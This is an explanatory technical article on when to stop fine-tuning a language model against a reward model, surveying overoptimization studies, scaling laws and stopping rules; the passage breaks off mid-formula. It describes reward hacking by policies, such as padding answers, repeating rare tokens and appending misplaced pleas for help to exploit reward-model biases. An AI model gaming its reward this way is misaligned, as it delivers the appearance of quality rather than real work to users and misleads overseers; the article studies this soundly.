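# Stopping criteria for fine-tuning a model against a reward model

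## How a model is fine-tuned against a reward model, and what a stopping rule consists of

A stopping rule, or stopping criterion, determines when the training of a machine-learning model ends and which saved copy of the model its developers keep. The choice matters especially in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods for making a language model's outputs suit the people who use it. People compare pairs of outputs, a second model called the reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the language model toward outputs that the reward model scores highly. The reward model's predictions contain errors, and with enough training the language model learns to exploit them, so its scores can keep rising while its outputs get worse.

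Fine-tuning against a reward model involves three models. The policy is the language model being trained. The starting model is the policy before this training, usually a model that has already learned to imitate human-written answers (supervised fine-tuning). The reward model takes a prompt and an output and returns a number. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, built all three at OpenAI to summarize Reddit posts. Labellers preferred summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter policy to human-written ones 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a model ten times as large that had only supervised training.

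### The reward model and its scores

To build a reward model, engineers usually take a language model and add a small output layer that produces one number. The training data are comparisons: a prompt x, the output y⁺ that a labeller chose, and the output y⁻ that the labeller rejected. Training minimizes the pairwise loss

loss = −E[ log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) ], with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

where r(x, y) is the score and E is the average over all comparisons. The function σ turns a difference between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50 percent, a lead of 0.9 gives 71 percent and a lead of 3 gives 95 percent. The loss is small when the reward model gave a high probability to the choice that the labeller made.

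The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, as Lambert (2026) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The scale therefore has no absolute zero, and a score of 4 is neither good nor bad on its own. The constant could even differ from one prompt to the next without changing the loss, because both outputs in a comparison answer the same prompt. A sample log in *PPO Trainer*, Hugging Face's documentation for an open-source training program, lists 3.92 for the summary of one Reddit post and 6.84 for the summary of another. The pairwise loss never compares summaries of different posts, so the gap is no evidence that the second summary is better.

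A score needs a reference point to be interpreted. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their finished reward model so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. For a stopping decision, the natural reference is the starting model. The developer runs it on the same prompts, averages its scores, and subtracts that average from the policy's. This cancels the unknown constants and leaves the gain since training began.

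### One training step

Fine-tuning against a reward model repeats a single step, often thousands of times. An older edition of the same documentation, Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* for version 0.11 of the software, shows the loop in a few lines of code. The program takes a batch of prompts from a dataset, and the policy generates an output for each. The reward model scores each output as a whole. A frozen copy of the starting model then computes the probability it would have given the same text, which shows how far the policy has moved.

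An algorithm then updates the policy's weights. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) raises the probability of outputs that scored higher than a learned model predicted and lowers the probability of the others. It also removes the incentive to change a probability by more than a set fraction, commonly 20 percent, on one batch. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) works in much the same way, but it replaces the learned model's prediction with the average score of several outputs drawn for the same prompt.

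After the update, the program logs the results. In the current version of the Hugging Face trainer, the log includes the mean score, the mean distance from the starting model, and a few sample outputs for a person to read. The program also saves a checkpoint every 500 steps by default, which is a copy of the policy that the developer can return to later. The program then starts the next batch.

The distance in that log is the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence). With π for the policy and π₀ for the starting model,

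KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[ log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x) ],

where the average runs over outputs y that the policy itself generates. Natural logarithms give the result in nats. Intuitively, KL measures how much more probable the policy makes its own outputs than the starting model did: at 3 nats, the typical factor is e³, or about 20. It is zero only when the two models produce identical distributions.

Because the average runs over the policy's own outputs, KL grows large when the policy favours text that was improbable under the starting model, but increases little when the policy stops producing some of the starting model's text. If the policy dropped half of the starting model's answers, measured by probability, and kept the rest in the same proportions, KL would be only log 2, or about 0.69 nats.

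Many runs also put KL into the reward. Stiennon and colleagues trained on

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ],

in which the coefficient β sets the price of moving away. They gave two reasons for the penalty: it deters the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps outputs close to those on which the reward model had trained. The penalty slows the drift without ending the run. It is also optional. Lambert notes that many recent runs on reasoning tasks switch it off; these use verifiable rewards, which come from a check such as a unit test or an answer key and involve no learned preference model.

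### Proxy reward, gold reward and overoptimization

Training raises the proxy reward, which is the reward model's score. It stands in for the gold reward, the standard that a study treats as true quality, which is either human judgement or a larger reward model used in place of human judges. Overoptimization is training past the point at which gains in proxy reward stop bringing gains in gold reward. Stiennon and colleagues observed this when they optimized policies to varying degrees against an early reward model and asked labellers to compare the results with the reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but under heavy optimization the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with the labellers' preferences.

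Reward hacking is narrower than overoptimization. It is a specific behaviour that earns proxy reward without doing the intended task. One of Lambert's examples is a model that repeats rare tokens because an accident of the reward model's training gave those tokens high scores. A reader can spot this in a single output, whereas overoptimization is a relation between two averages, so detecting it requires measuring both. The two need not appear together. For example, a policy can lose quality as padding and hedging slowly increase, even if no single answer contains an obvious trick.

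The training log records the proxy reward but usually not the gold reward, which requires human labour. Hugging Face advises users who are debugging a run that the reward, after the KL penalty, "should keep going up". This is a sensible test for broken code, but it can't show when to stop, since the reward can keep rising after training has begun to do harm.

### The parts of a stopping rule

A stopping rule has four parts. The signal is the quantity the developer watches. The condition defines which values of the signal count against continuing. Patience is the number of consecutive bad evaluations allowed before the run ends. The last part is an instruction about which checkpoint to keep.

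In an invented example, a developer evaluates the policy every 500 steps. The stopping rule's signal is a held-out score, which comes from an evaluation that isn't used to train the policy. The score is the share of 500 prompts on which people prefer the policy's output to the starting model's, so 50 percent means no change. An evaluation is bad if it fails to beat the best score so far. Patience is two, and the rule keeps the checkpoint with the best held-out score.

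| Evaluation | Step | Proxy reward, gain over starting model | KL (nats) | Held-out score | Bad evaluations in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 0.5 | 2 | 56% | 0 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.9 | 5 | 61% | 0 |
| 3 | 1,500 | 1.2 | 9 | 60% | 1 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 1.5 | 14 | 64% | 0 |
| 5 | 2,500 | 1.7 | 20 | 62% | 1 |
| 6 | 3,000 | 1.9 | 27 | 58% | 2 |

The run ends at the sixth evaluation, and the developer keeps the checkpoint from step 2,000. Changing any one part of the rule changes the outcome. With a patience of one, the dip at the third evaluation would have ended the run and left the developer with the 61 percent checkpoint. That dip may well have been chance, because with 500 prompts a score near 60 percent has a standard error of about 2 points. If the rule kept the last checkpoint instead of the best, the developer would end up with a 58 percent checkpoint after training for 3,000 steps.

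Rules based on other signals would have given different results on the same run. The proxy reward rises at every evaluation, so a rule that waited for it to fall would never have stopped the run. A rule that allowed at most 8 nats of KL would have stopped it at the third evaluation and kept the second checkpoint.

Developers who don't choose a stopping rule still follow one. The example code in version 0.11 of the Hugging Face trainer runs through its data ten times and saves the policy once, at the end. The rule's signal is the step count, its condition is reaching a number fixed beforehand, and the checkpoint kept is the last one. The current Hugging Face settings include an option to reload the best checkpoint when training ends, but it is off by default. A separate, optional setting specifies the metric that defines "best".

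### Early stopping in supervised learning, and why it does not carry over

The idea of monitoring a signal and stopping when it starts to worsen comes from supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. The developer splits the examples into a training set and a validation set, trains only on the first, and periodically measures the error on the second. Both errors fall at first. Later the model begins to overfit, memorizing peculiarities of the training examples, and the validation error rises while the training error continues to fall. Early stopping ends the run when the validation error starts to rise and restores the weights from just before the rise. Validation error often fluctuates, so practical versions add patience, which means waiting for a set number of checks without improvement before stopping.

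Early stopping works because training error and validation error measure the same thing on different examples, so any gap that opens between them must come from a failure to generalize. It suits reward models well because they are trained by supervised learning, and the developer can hold back some of the human comparisons and check the model's predictions against them. According to Lambert, most developers take a cruder precaution against overfitting and train the reward model for a single pass over the data.

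The method can fail when applied to the policy. The developer sets aside some prompts, periodically scores the policy's answers to them with the reward model, and waits for the average score to drop, but that average can keep rising long after quality has begun to fall. In *Lecture 9*, a companion to the textbook, Lambert stresses that an overoptimized policy improves its reward-model scores on the validation set too, and calls this a measurement problem rather than a generalization problem.

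The proxy reward is r = g + e, where g is the gold reward on the same scale and e is the reward model's error. The average proxy reward on unseen prompts is therefore the average of g plus the average of e. Training raises r regardless of which term increases. If the policy learns a general habit that raises e, it will repeat that habit on unseen prompts, and the same reward model will make the same mistake there.

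A preference for longer text is one such bias. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers improve summaries with small edits and then tested whether the reward model scored the improved version higher. When the edits made the summary shorter, their larger reward model preferred the improved version only 62.6 percent of the time, compared with 76.4 percent for human evaluators. A policy can therefore gain some reward by writing longer summaries without making them better, as easily on new posts as on familiar ones. Their policies did learn to write longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered the rate at which people preferred them to the reference summaries by about 5 percentage points. Most of the gain remained, with the larger policy's summaries still preferred about 65 percent of the time, so quality did not collapse.

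Fresh prompts will reveal a policy that has memorized good answers to the training prompts. To detect overoptimization, however, the developer needs scores from people, another reward model or some other test whose errors differ from those of the reward model used in training.

The older literature blurs the distinction between overfitting and over-optimization. Stiennon and colleagues wrote in a caption that optimization against their reward model "eventually overfits", but elsewhere they called the same results over-optimization. A reader who takes "overfits" literally will try to fix the problem by adding more prompts.

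### Two procedures called early stopping

PPO has a procedure called early stopping, which ends the updates on one batch but not the training run. PPO typically takes several gradient steps on each batch before collecting the next. Each step moves the policy further from the version that generated the batch, so the batch becomes a poorer guide. In OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization*, a page of teaching material with code, the program stops updating on a batch if the mean KL between the new policy and the old one passes a threshold, usually 0.01 or 0.05. By default, the code allows up to 80 gradient steps per batch. After stopping early, the program collects a fresh batch and continues training, up to a total of 50 rounds.

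*You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) uses the name in the same sense. Its method, Early Stopping Policy Optimization, drops PPO's clipping and uses how far the probability ratios between the new and old policies have strayed to decide when to stop optimizing on the current batch. The method consistently outperformed PPO on simulated control tasks. Those results concern the stability of single updates and have no bearing on when to end a run against a flawed reward model.

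Configuration files can cause the same confusion. In version 0.11 of the Hugging Face trainer, the "early_stopping" switch halts only the inner PPO loop, based on "target_kl", which defaults to 1.0. A separate setting, "target", defaults to 6.0 and controls the penalty on distance from the starting model. A third setting sets the length of the run, at 20,000 steps. Ray, a library for distributed computing, also keeps the condition that ends the run separate from PPO's KL settings.

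The inner KL compares consecutive versions of the policy, while a rule for the whole run needs the KL from the starting model. A tight limit on the inner KL does little to limit the KL from the starting model. If the mean of a normal distribution shifts by the same amount in the same direction at every update, its KL from the original distribution grows with the square of the number of updates. One hundred updates of 0.01 nats each would bring that KL to 100 nats without triggering the inner limit.

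## Why quality can fall while the reward keeps rising

In the experiment where human labellers detected overoptimization, Stiennon and colleagues controlled how hard PPO optimized each policy by varying β, the coefficient on the penalty for moving away from the starting model. They trained policies against the same early 1.3-billion-parameter reward model with β at 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05, and these ended 3.8, 9.4 and 19 nats from the starting model, respectively. Another policy, which the researchers called overoptimized, reached 250 nats.

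In nearly all the summaries from the policy at 250 nats, somebody "stubbornly postponees" something (the spelling is the policy's), followed by three question marks, a complaint about negative effects, and often a closing "pls halp". The summaries still convey the rough gist of each post. A separate test suggests that the plea for help came from a bias in the reward model. The researchers took posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the human-written summaries. A reward model with 1.3 billion parameters scored the version with the added question higher about 66 percent of the time, and one with 6.7 billion did so about 25 percent of the time. This bias does limited harm when the reward model compares ordinary summaries, because few of them end in a misplaced plea, but a policy that has learned to exploit it can add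 the plea to every summary.

Stiennon and colleagues also tried best-of-n, which involves no further training and simply keeps the highest-scoring of n outputs from the starting model. At the same average reward, labellers found best-of-n and PPO summaries about equally good, although PPO had moved further from the starting model in KL divergence. They then replaced the reward model with ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level, so the problem isn't limited to learned reward models.

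### Measuring the curve with a model in place of human judges

Measuring precisely how quality rises and then falls takes more comparisons than most researchers can afford to buy from people. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. It had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an OpenAI project that trained models to follow written instructions.

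The starting model generated pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold model labelled 100,000 of these pairs, always preferring the answer it scored higher. The researchers held back 10 percent of the labelled pairs for validation and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a policy, usually one with 1.2 billion parameters, against each proxy by PPO or best-of-n. They switched off the KL penalty in nearly all the PPO runs because, in their setting, it widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. They recorded the gold score throughout but did not use it in the optimization. They set the starting model's average gold score to 0 and scaled gold scores to a variance of 1, so a gold gain of 1 is one standard deviation.

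The proxy reward kept climbing while the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. To describe the curve, Gao and colleagues used d = √KL as their measure of distance. KL grew roughly with the square of the step count in their PPO runs, which makes d roughly proportional to training time. For best-of-n no measurement is necessary, because a formula gives the distance directly: KL = log n − (n − 1)/n. The gold gain R then followed

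best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are positive constants fitted to each reward model. This β is unrelated to the penalty coefficient in the reward. Roughly speaking, α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast the improvement wears off.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the new points fell close to the predicted curve. The formula for reinforcement learning is less well supported. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it can't be right very near the start, but they kept it because the alternatives fitted or extrapolated less well. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, which is unfortunate because that is the score developers normally see when choosing a stopping point.

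These curves are averages over many prompts, and results on single prompts are much less orderly. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the proxy picked the correct answer, "A sponge", at n = 10, with a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100 it picked an answer about a tornado, with a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000 it picked one about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, so the gold model rated a wrong answer above the right one. The experiment measures the gap between a small reward model and a large one, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out the gap between labels and what people actually want.

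### Where the peak lies

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

d = α/(2β), with height α²/(4β).

With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold gain peaks at 1 when d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4 nats. Solving log n − (n − 1)/n = 4 gives n of about 147. Generating and scoring more candidates than that makes the chosen answer worse on average. At n = 60,000, the gain is down to about 0.66.

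For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β. Setting it to zero gives

d = exp(α/β − 1), with height βd.

With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at d = e^1.5, about 4.5, which is 20 nats, and the gain there is 1.8. The gain is back to zero at 148 nats. (The two sets of coefficients are separate inventions, so comparing the two peaks means nothing.)

The top of this curve is fairly flat. Stopping at 10 nats would give up about 5 percent of the best possible gain, and stopping at 40 nats about 7 percent. A developer who knew the curve could therefore be wrong by a factor of two in KL at little cost. The trouble is knowing the curve. The ratio α/β sits in an exponent, so a modest change in β moves the peak a long way:

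| β (with α = 1) | KL at the peak (nats) | Gold gain at the peak | KL where the gain is back to zero (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 1.4 | 55 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 1.8 | 148 |
| 0.3 | 106 | 3.1 | 786 |

Suppose a developer finds that a limit of 106 nats is best for the reward model in the bottom row, and keeps that limit after switching to the reward model in the top row. The new policy would end up worse than the model it started from.

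### Why noise alone cannot cause the fall

A natural first explanation is that the reward model's scores are noisy, and that optimization picks out lucky errors along with good answers. This happens, but it can't produce a peak. Let X be the gold reward of an output, let Z be noise that is independent of it, and let the proxy be X + Z. If both are normally distributed, Gao and colleagues show that

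expected gold gain = proxy gain × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

Gold reward X and noise Z contribute to a high proxy score in proportion to their variances. With Var(X) = 4 and Var(Z) = 1, gold reward accounts for 80 percent of a proxy gain on average, so a proxy gain of 2 points brings an expected gold gain of 1.6, and a gain of 10 brings 8. With Var(Z) = 16, the share falls to 20 percent. It stays positive however large the noise variance is, so a higher proxy reward still means a higher gold reward on average. In the experiments, gold reward eventually fell, so either the noise breaks these assumptions, for instance by having very heavy tails, or something other than noise caused the decline.

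A constant error is harmless too. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that it leaves the ranking of outputs intact, so choosing the best of n can't lower true quality as n grows. For quality to fall, the error has to grow along with the behaviour that training encourages. Lambert's textbook chapter *Over Optimization* calls over-optimization "fundamental and unavoidable with RLHF" because a learned reward is always imperfect, but that is too strong if it means that every imperfect reward model must produce a decline.

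Gao and colleagues think this happened mainly because the policy began producing answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. Suppose the training comparisons contain answers of 50 to 150 words, and the longer answer is usually the more informative one. A reward model could learn to score longer answers higher, and its scores would be fine for answers in that range. Optimization then produces answers of 400 words. The score keeps rising with length, although the added length stopped helping readers long before. Each further step lowers quality while raising the score, an effect that independent noise could not produce, however large it was.

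"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the slower rise of gold reward than proxy reward from the start, which shows up in α, to noise. It attributes most of β to failures on unfamiliar outputs. For a developer, noise is a reason to discount the reported gain, but only failures on unfamiliar outputs are a reason to stop.

### Reward model size and data

If β reflects how badly the reward model fails on unfamiliar outputs, a better reward model should have a smaller β. Gao and colleagues found this when they varied the size of the proxy reward model and kept the policy and the data fixed. In the reinforcement learning runs, a single α fit all sizes, and β fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. Larger reward models therefore moved the peak further out and higher, as in successive rows of the table above.

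More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Repeating the same comparisons helped much less than adding new ones. A model that guesses has a validation loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons brought the loss to 0.686, four passes over the same 2,000 to 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 to 0.655. The researchers could not find a clean rule for how α and β depend on the amount of data.

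Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply a candidate. They derive a ceiling on the gold gain from M comparisons and a budget of K nats:

gain ≤ σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ),

where σ is the standard deviation of gold rewards and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The best of N draws from a normal distribution lies about σ√(2 log N) above the mean. A budget of K nats allows a choice among roughly e^K answers. M comparisons mention at most 2M answers, and in this simplified model they carry no information about any others. Whichever number is smaller limits the gain.

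The useful KL budget therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so collecting ten times as many adds about 2.3 nats. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only 37 percent.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues repeated the design of Gao and colleagues with newer models. The gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the proxies were models from Alibaba's open Qwen3 family with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and applied best-of-n with n up to 8,192. With noise-free labels, the peak gold gain closely followed √log M, with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost equally well, so the square root is less certain than the slow growth. They didn't train any policies. PPO uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so their budgets in nats don't transfer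 to a PPO run.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) trained policies on creative writing. Each reward model was a language model that read two stories and wrote down which was better. The gold judge, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters trained on Reddit votes, agreed with the votes on 79 percent of held-out pairs. For a policy with 4 billion parameters, replacing a reward model of the same size with one of 14 billion raised the best gold rating from 1,488 to 1,719 Elo points, when both reward models gave verdicts without explanation. A reward model larger than the policy can therefore still be worth the extra compute.

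In the newer experiments, accuracy on a fixed test set was also a poor guide to how well a judge trained a policy. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on held-out stories than judges that gave only a verdict, but the verdict-only judges produced the better policy at its peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. Even among checkpoints of one reasoning judge, a version with 79.2 percent accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3 percent. By contrast, Gao and colleagues had earlier found weak evidence that two reward models with equal validation loss would withstand optimization equally well, whatever their size and data.

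Between their peak and final checkpoints, policies lost an average of 60 Elo points under verdict-only judges and 130 under reasoning judges. On the usual Elo scale, a 130-point gap means that the gold judge would prefer the peak version about 68 percent of the time. The gold judge was a verdict-only Qwen3 model, so it may have favoured policies trained under verdict-only judges. When a different Qwen3 model compared the best outputs, it chose the verdict-only side in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to an even split to show which side was better. The evidence that training continued past the peak is stronger than the evidence for ranking one kind of judge above the other.

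### Policy size

Gao and colleagues found little evidence that a more capable policy finds the reward model's weaknesses sooner. They compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. The larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. They tested only two sizes. They also warned that their scaling laws might break down once models could deliberately manipulate the reward, which they thought the models of 2022 were too weak to do.

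Newer results suggest the opposite, at least for some judges. Raychev and colleagues trained policies of four sizes against a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge for about 460 steps. The two smallest policies, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, reached their best gold rating near the end. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320, and the 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130. The largest policy also had the highest peak, but a step count taken from a smaller policy's run would have trained it about 200 steps or more past that peak. The comparison with the 2022 study isn't exact, because the two studies used different training algorithms and one located the peak in nats, the other in steps.

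### Methods without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the starting model. DPO may still overoptimize, even though it has no separate proxy to exploit.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) showed that quality can also fall with methods that train no separate reward model. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, each at seven strengths of the constraint that holds the policy near its starting point. GPT-4 compared the results with the summaries in the dataset. For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence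 from the starting policy grew. Under a loose constraint, the best checkpoint often came after only 25 percent of a single pass over the data, so a developer who ran the customary full pass and kept the last checkpoint would have lost part of the gain.

The reinforcement learning formula of Gao and colleagues also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, which is essentially the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The data therefore support a win rate that rises and then falls, but they don't determine the exact shape of the curve.

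DPO still has an implicit reward model. It treats c · log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] as the score of an answer, where π is the trained policy, π₀ is the starting model and c is a constant, and fits that score to the comparisons. The comparisons cover a tiny fraction of all possible answers and leave the rest almost unconstrained. Rafailov and colleagues illustrate this with three possible answers, A, B and C. One comparison in the data favours A over B, another favours B over A, and C never appears. If the starting model gives A and B equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever the trained policy also does. The policy can therefore reach the same minimum by giving A and B 50 percent each or by giving them 1 percent each and C the other 98 percent. In a small artificial environment, all three methods they tested shifted substantial probability onto sequences that were absent from the training data.

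Model size mattered more here than in the 2022 experiments. The smallest model began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO. In these methods the policy also serves as the reward model, so a larger policy means a larger reward model. The result therefore doesn't contradict the weak effect of policy size that Gao and colleagues found.

Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the hidden reward model's accuracy at ranking pairs of answers was clearly related to the win rate. Waiting for the loss to stop improving would therefore have been a poor stopping rule.

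Quality can also fall when the reward comes from a rubric, a list of written criteria against which a model grades each answer. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a medical run in which the gold score on a different set of medical questions peaked at 31.2 percent near step 240. By step 600 it had fallen, while the rubric score had risen to 72 percent. In a science run the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

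### Retraining the reward model between rounds

If the decline comes from outputs that the reward model has never seen, an obvious remedy is to show it some. In iterated RLHF, developers collect new comparisons on the latest policy's outputs, retrain the reward model and fine-tune again. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies for this. Suppose that k rounds each cover a distance d/k, that the distances add up, and that α and β stay the same. Adding up the gains of the k rounds gives

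R = d(α − β log d + β log k),

which exceeds the gain from a single round of the same total length by βd log k. The peak also moves out to k times the distance and becomes k times as high. With the earlier coefficients, two rounds would bring a gold gain of 3.6 where one brings 1.8, and four rounds would bring 7.2. They cautioned that the formula must fail when the rounds become short enough.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with small models: a policy of 410 million parameters, reward models of 70 and 160 million, and a gold model of 7 billion. In the first round, the gold score collapsed and became negative beyond a KL of about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL. Training the reward model on all comparisons so far worked better than using only the latest batch or a sample of fixed size. But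 most methods improved little after the third round, whereas the formula predicts that every round adds as much as the first. Some overoptimization remained at the end under every variant.

The starting point for each new round affects how much harm a late stop does. When Wolf and colleagues restarted from the original model each round, an overoptimized policy did no lasting damage because they used it only to generate material for new comparisons. The damage carried over when they continued from the previous round's policy, and the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though they kept retraining the reward model. Starting from a blend of old and new weights gave better results on average but did not fix the worst runs. Developers who plan to build each round on the last therefore have more reason to stop early.

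Updating the reward model with new comparisons may also help only briefly. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), the reward for training Qwen3-8B came from a proxy that learned only numerical scores from an expert model. Each update realigned the proxy with the expert, but the policy overoptimized it again within 200 steps. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written feedback was less prone to overoptimization under the same optimization pressure.

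## Stopping when the reward reaches a set value or stops rising

The stopping rules that need the fewest resources use only the reward and the step count, which the training program already logs. They require no labellers or second reward model, and they can be applied at every step. But neither quantity measures gold reward, so such a rule can end a run at the right point only if the developer knows from another source where that point is, or if the reward is so close to the real goal that both level off together.

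### Reward thresholds

A threshold rule ends the run when the average reward passes a level the developer set beforehand. A variant measures the share of outputs that meet a condition, such as passing every unit test, and stops when that share is high enough. The share is less sensitive to extreme scores. If 5 percent of outputs each gain 20 points by exploiting a flaw, the average rises by 1 point, but the share of outputs above any given score rises by at most 5 percentage points.

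Both quantities fluctuate from batch to batch. Suppose a batch holds 16 answers to each of 32 questions, a check marks each answer right or wrong, and the true pass rate is 60 percent. The measured rate has a standard error of about 2 points if the 512 answers are independent, and almost 9 points if all the answers to a question succeed or fail together. A rule that stops training the first time a batch crosses the threshold can be triggered by chance at every step. If the true rate stays two standard errors below the threshold, a single batch has about a 2 percent chance of crossing it, but the chance that at least one of 50 batches crosses it is about 68 percent.

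Smoothing the reward by averaging the last ten steps divides the standard error by about 3.2, so the same gap becomes more than six standard errors and false crossings almost never happen. It also delays stopping, because the average lags a steadily rising reward by 4.5 steps.

Choosing the reward value at which to stop is harder with a preference reward model than with a pass rate, because preference scores have no natural scale. The developer has to state the value as a gain over the starting model and choose it again whenever the reward model changes. The rule also needs a step limit in case the policy never reaches that value.

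The policy can also reach the set value by reward hacking. A policy that gains 1.0 from better answers meets the same threshold as one that gains 0.2 from better answers and 0.8 from padding. A typical overoptimized run, as Lambert describes it, reaches the higher thresholds only after scores on downstream evaluations have begun to fall.

### Finding the reward at which quality peaks

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, chose the level by measuring the "proxy point", their term for the reward value beyond which further gains lower true quality. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of an everyday conversation, using two rewards. METEOR measures how closely the line matches the one a person wrote, allowing for synonyms. The intent score is 1 if a classifier puts both lines in the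 same category, such as "question", and 0 otherwise. The researchers averaged six other automatic measures, three of word overlap and three of diversity and length, in place of human judgments of quality.

They first trained policies on one reward at a time, without a KL penalty, and recorded both rewards and the quality measure throughout. In both cases, quality rose and then fell. Because the two rewards are correlated, the best value of one depends on the other, so they fitted a surface to quality as a function of both and used its highest point to set the targets, which were 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent in their main experiments. That point is a prediction from the fitted surface, and no single run had reached it.

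Ending the run at these values is awkward, because the two rewards need not reach their targets at the same time. Moskovitz and colleagues instead let the run continue and controlled the pressure on each reward separately. In their best version the policy solves

minimize KL(π ‖ π₀) subject to v₁ = θ₁ and v₂ = θ₂,

where v₁ and v₂ are the policy's average rewards and θ₁ and θ₂ are the targets. The algorithm gives each reward a weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, and alternates between two updates. PPO improves the policy on the weighted sum of the rewards and the negative KL. Each multiplier then moves in proportion to θ − v, so it grows while its reward is below target and shrinks once the reward is above. The weights range from −1 to 1. A reward that overshoots can therefore receive a negative weight, and training pushes it back down. Once both rewards are on target, the KL term draws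 the policy back toward the starting model.

This version ended with better quality than ordinary PPO, even though the researchers tuned PPO's fixed reward weights over the same number of runs. It was also more stable when they trained three times as long. A variant with weights between 0 and 1, which can stop rewarding a component but can't push it down, did almost as well, although its intent score drifted past the target. A third variant maximized both rewards under a ceiling and did worse, probably because its multipliers swung back and forth.

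The targets had to be fairly accurate. When Moskovitz and colleagues lowered them by 10 percent, quality rose faster at first but levelled off lower. When the targets were raised by 10 percent, the policy kept optimizing rewards after they had stopped being useful, and quality again suffered.

Calibration took a lot of compute relative to the training itself. Finding the proxy points took ten runs of 8 to 10 hours each on an A100 GPU, or 80 to 100 GPU-hours before the final run began. A version that uses less compute searches for the targets within one run of about 20 hours. It keeps three candidate pairs of targets, trains the policy toward each, measures the resulting quality and replaces the worst pair with a new guess. This search found good policies, but one run settled on a lower local maximum. The researchers also warn that the range of reachable targets was small, so the first guesses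 may have included a good one by chance.

The experiment's quality measure was free to compute, unlike human ratings. The researchers chose it because it peaks and then falls under both rewards, not because it reflects what people prefer. The experiment shows that constraints can hold rewards at chosen values and that the choice of values matters. It remains unclear how precisely a developer could locate the peak from a few hundred human ratings. A developer who can afford such ratings throughout training could also use them directly to decide when to stop, so calibration makes most sense when several later runs will use the same reward model and starting model.

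Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* that a cap on reward is too conservative, because it restrains high-scoring answers even when the reward model can judge them. They counted an answer as supported only if the reward model's training data supported every token in its context. Their method penalizes only unsupported tokens. The reward model agreed with a gold model on 75.9 percent of comparisons between supported answers and 58.1 percent of comparisons between unsupported ones. These figures suggest that no single reward value marks the point where a reward model stops being useful, since its reliability depends heavily on which answers it is scoring.

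### Plateau and drawdown rules

A developer with no particular level in mind can watch the shape of the curve. A plateau rule stops the run when recent progress is small compared with total progress. Ghosh, Bhargava and Dutta (2026), in *Compute-Efficient GRPO Training*, write the condition as

(r_t − r_{t−k}) / (r_t − r₁) ≤ δ,

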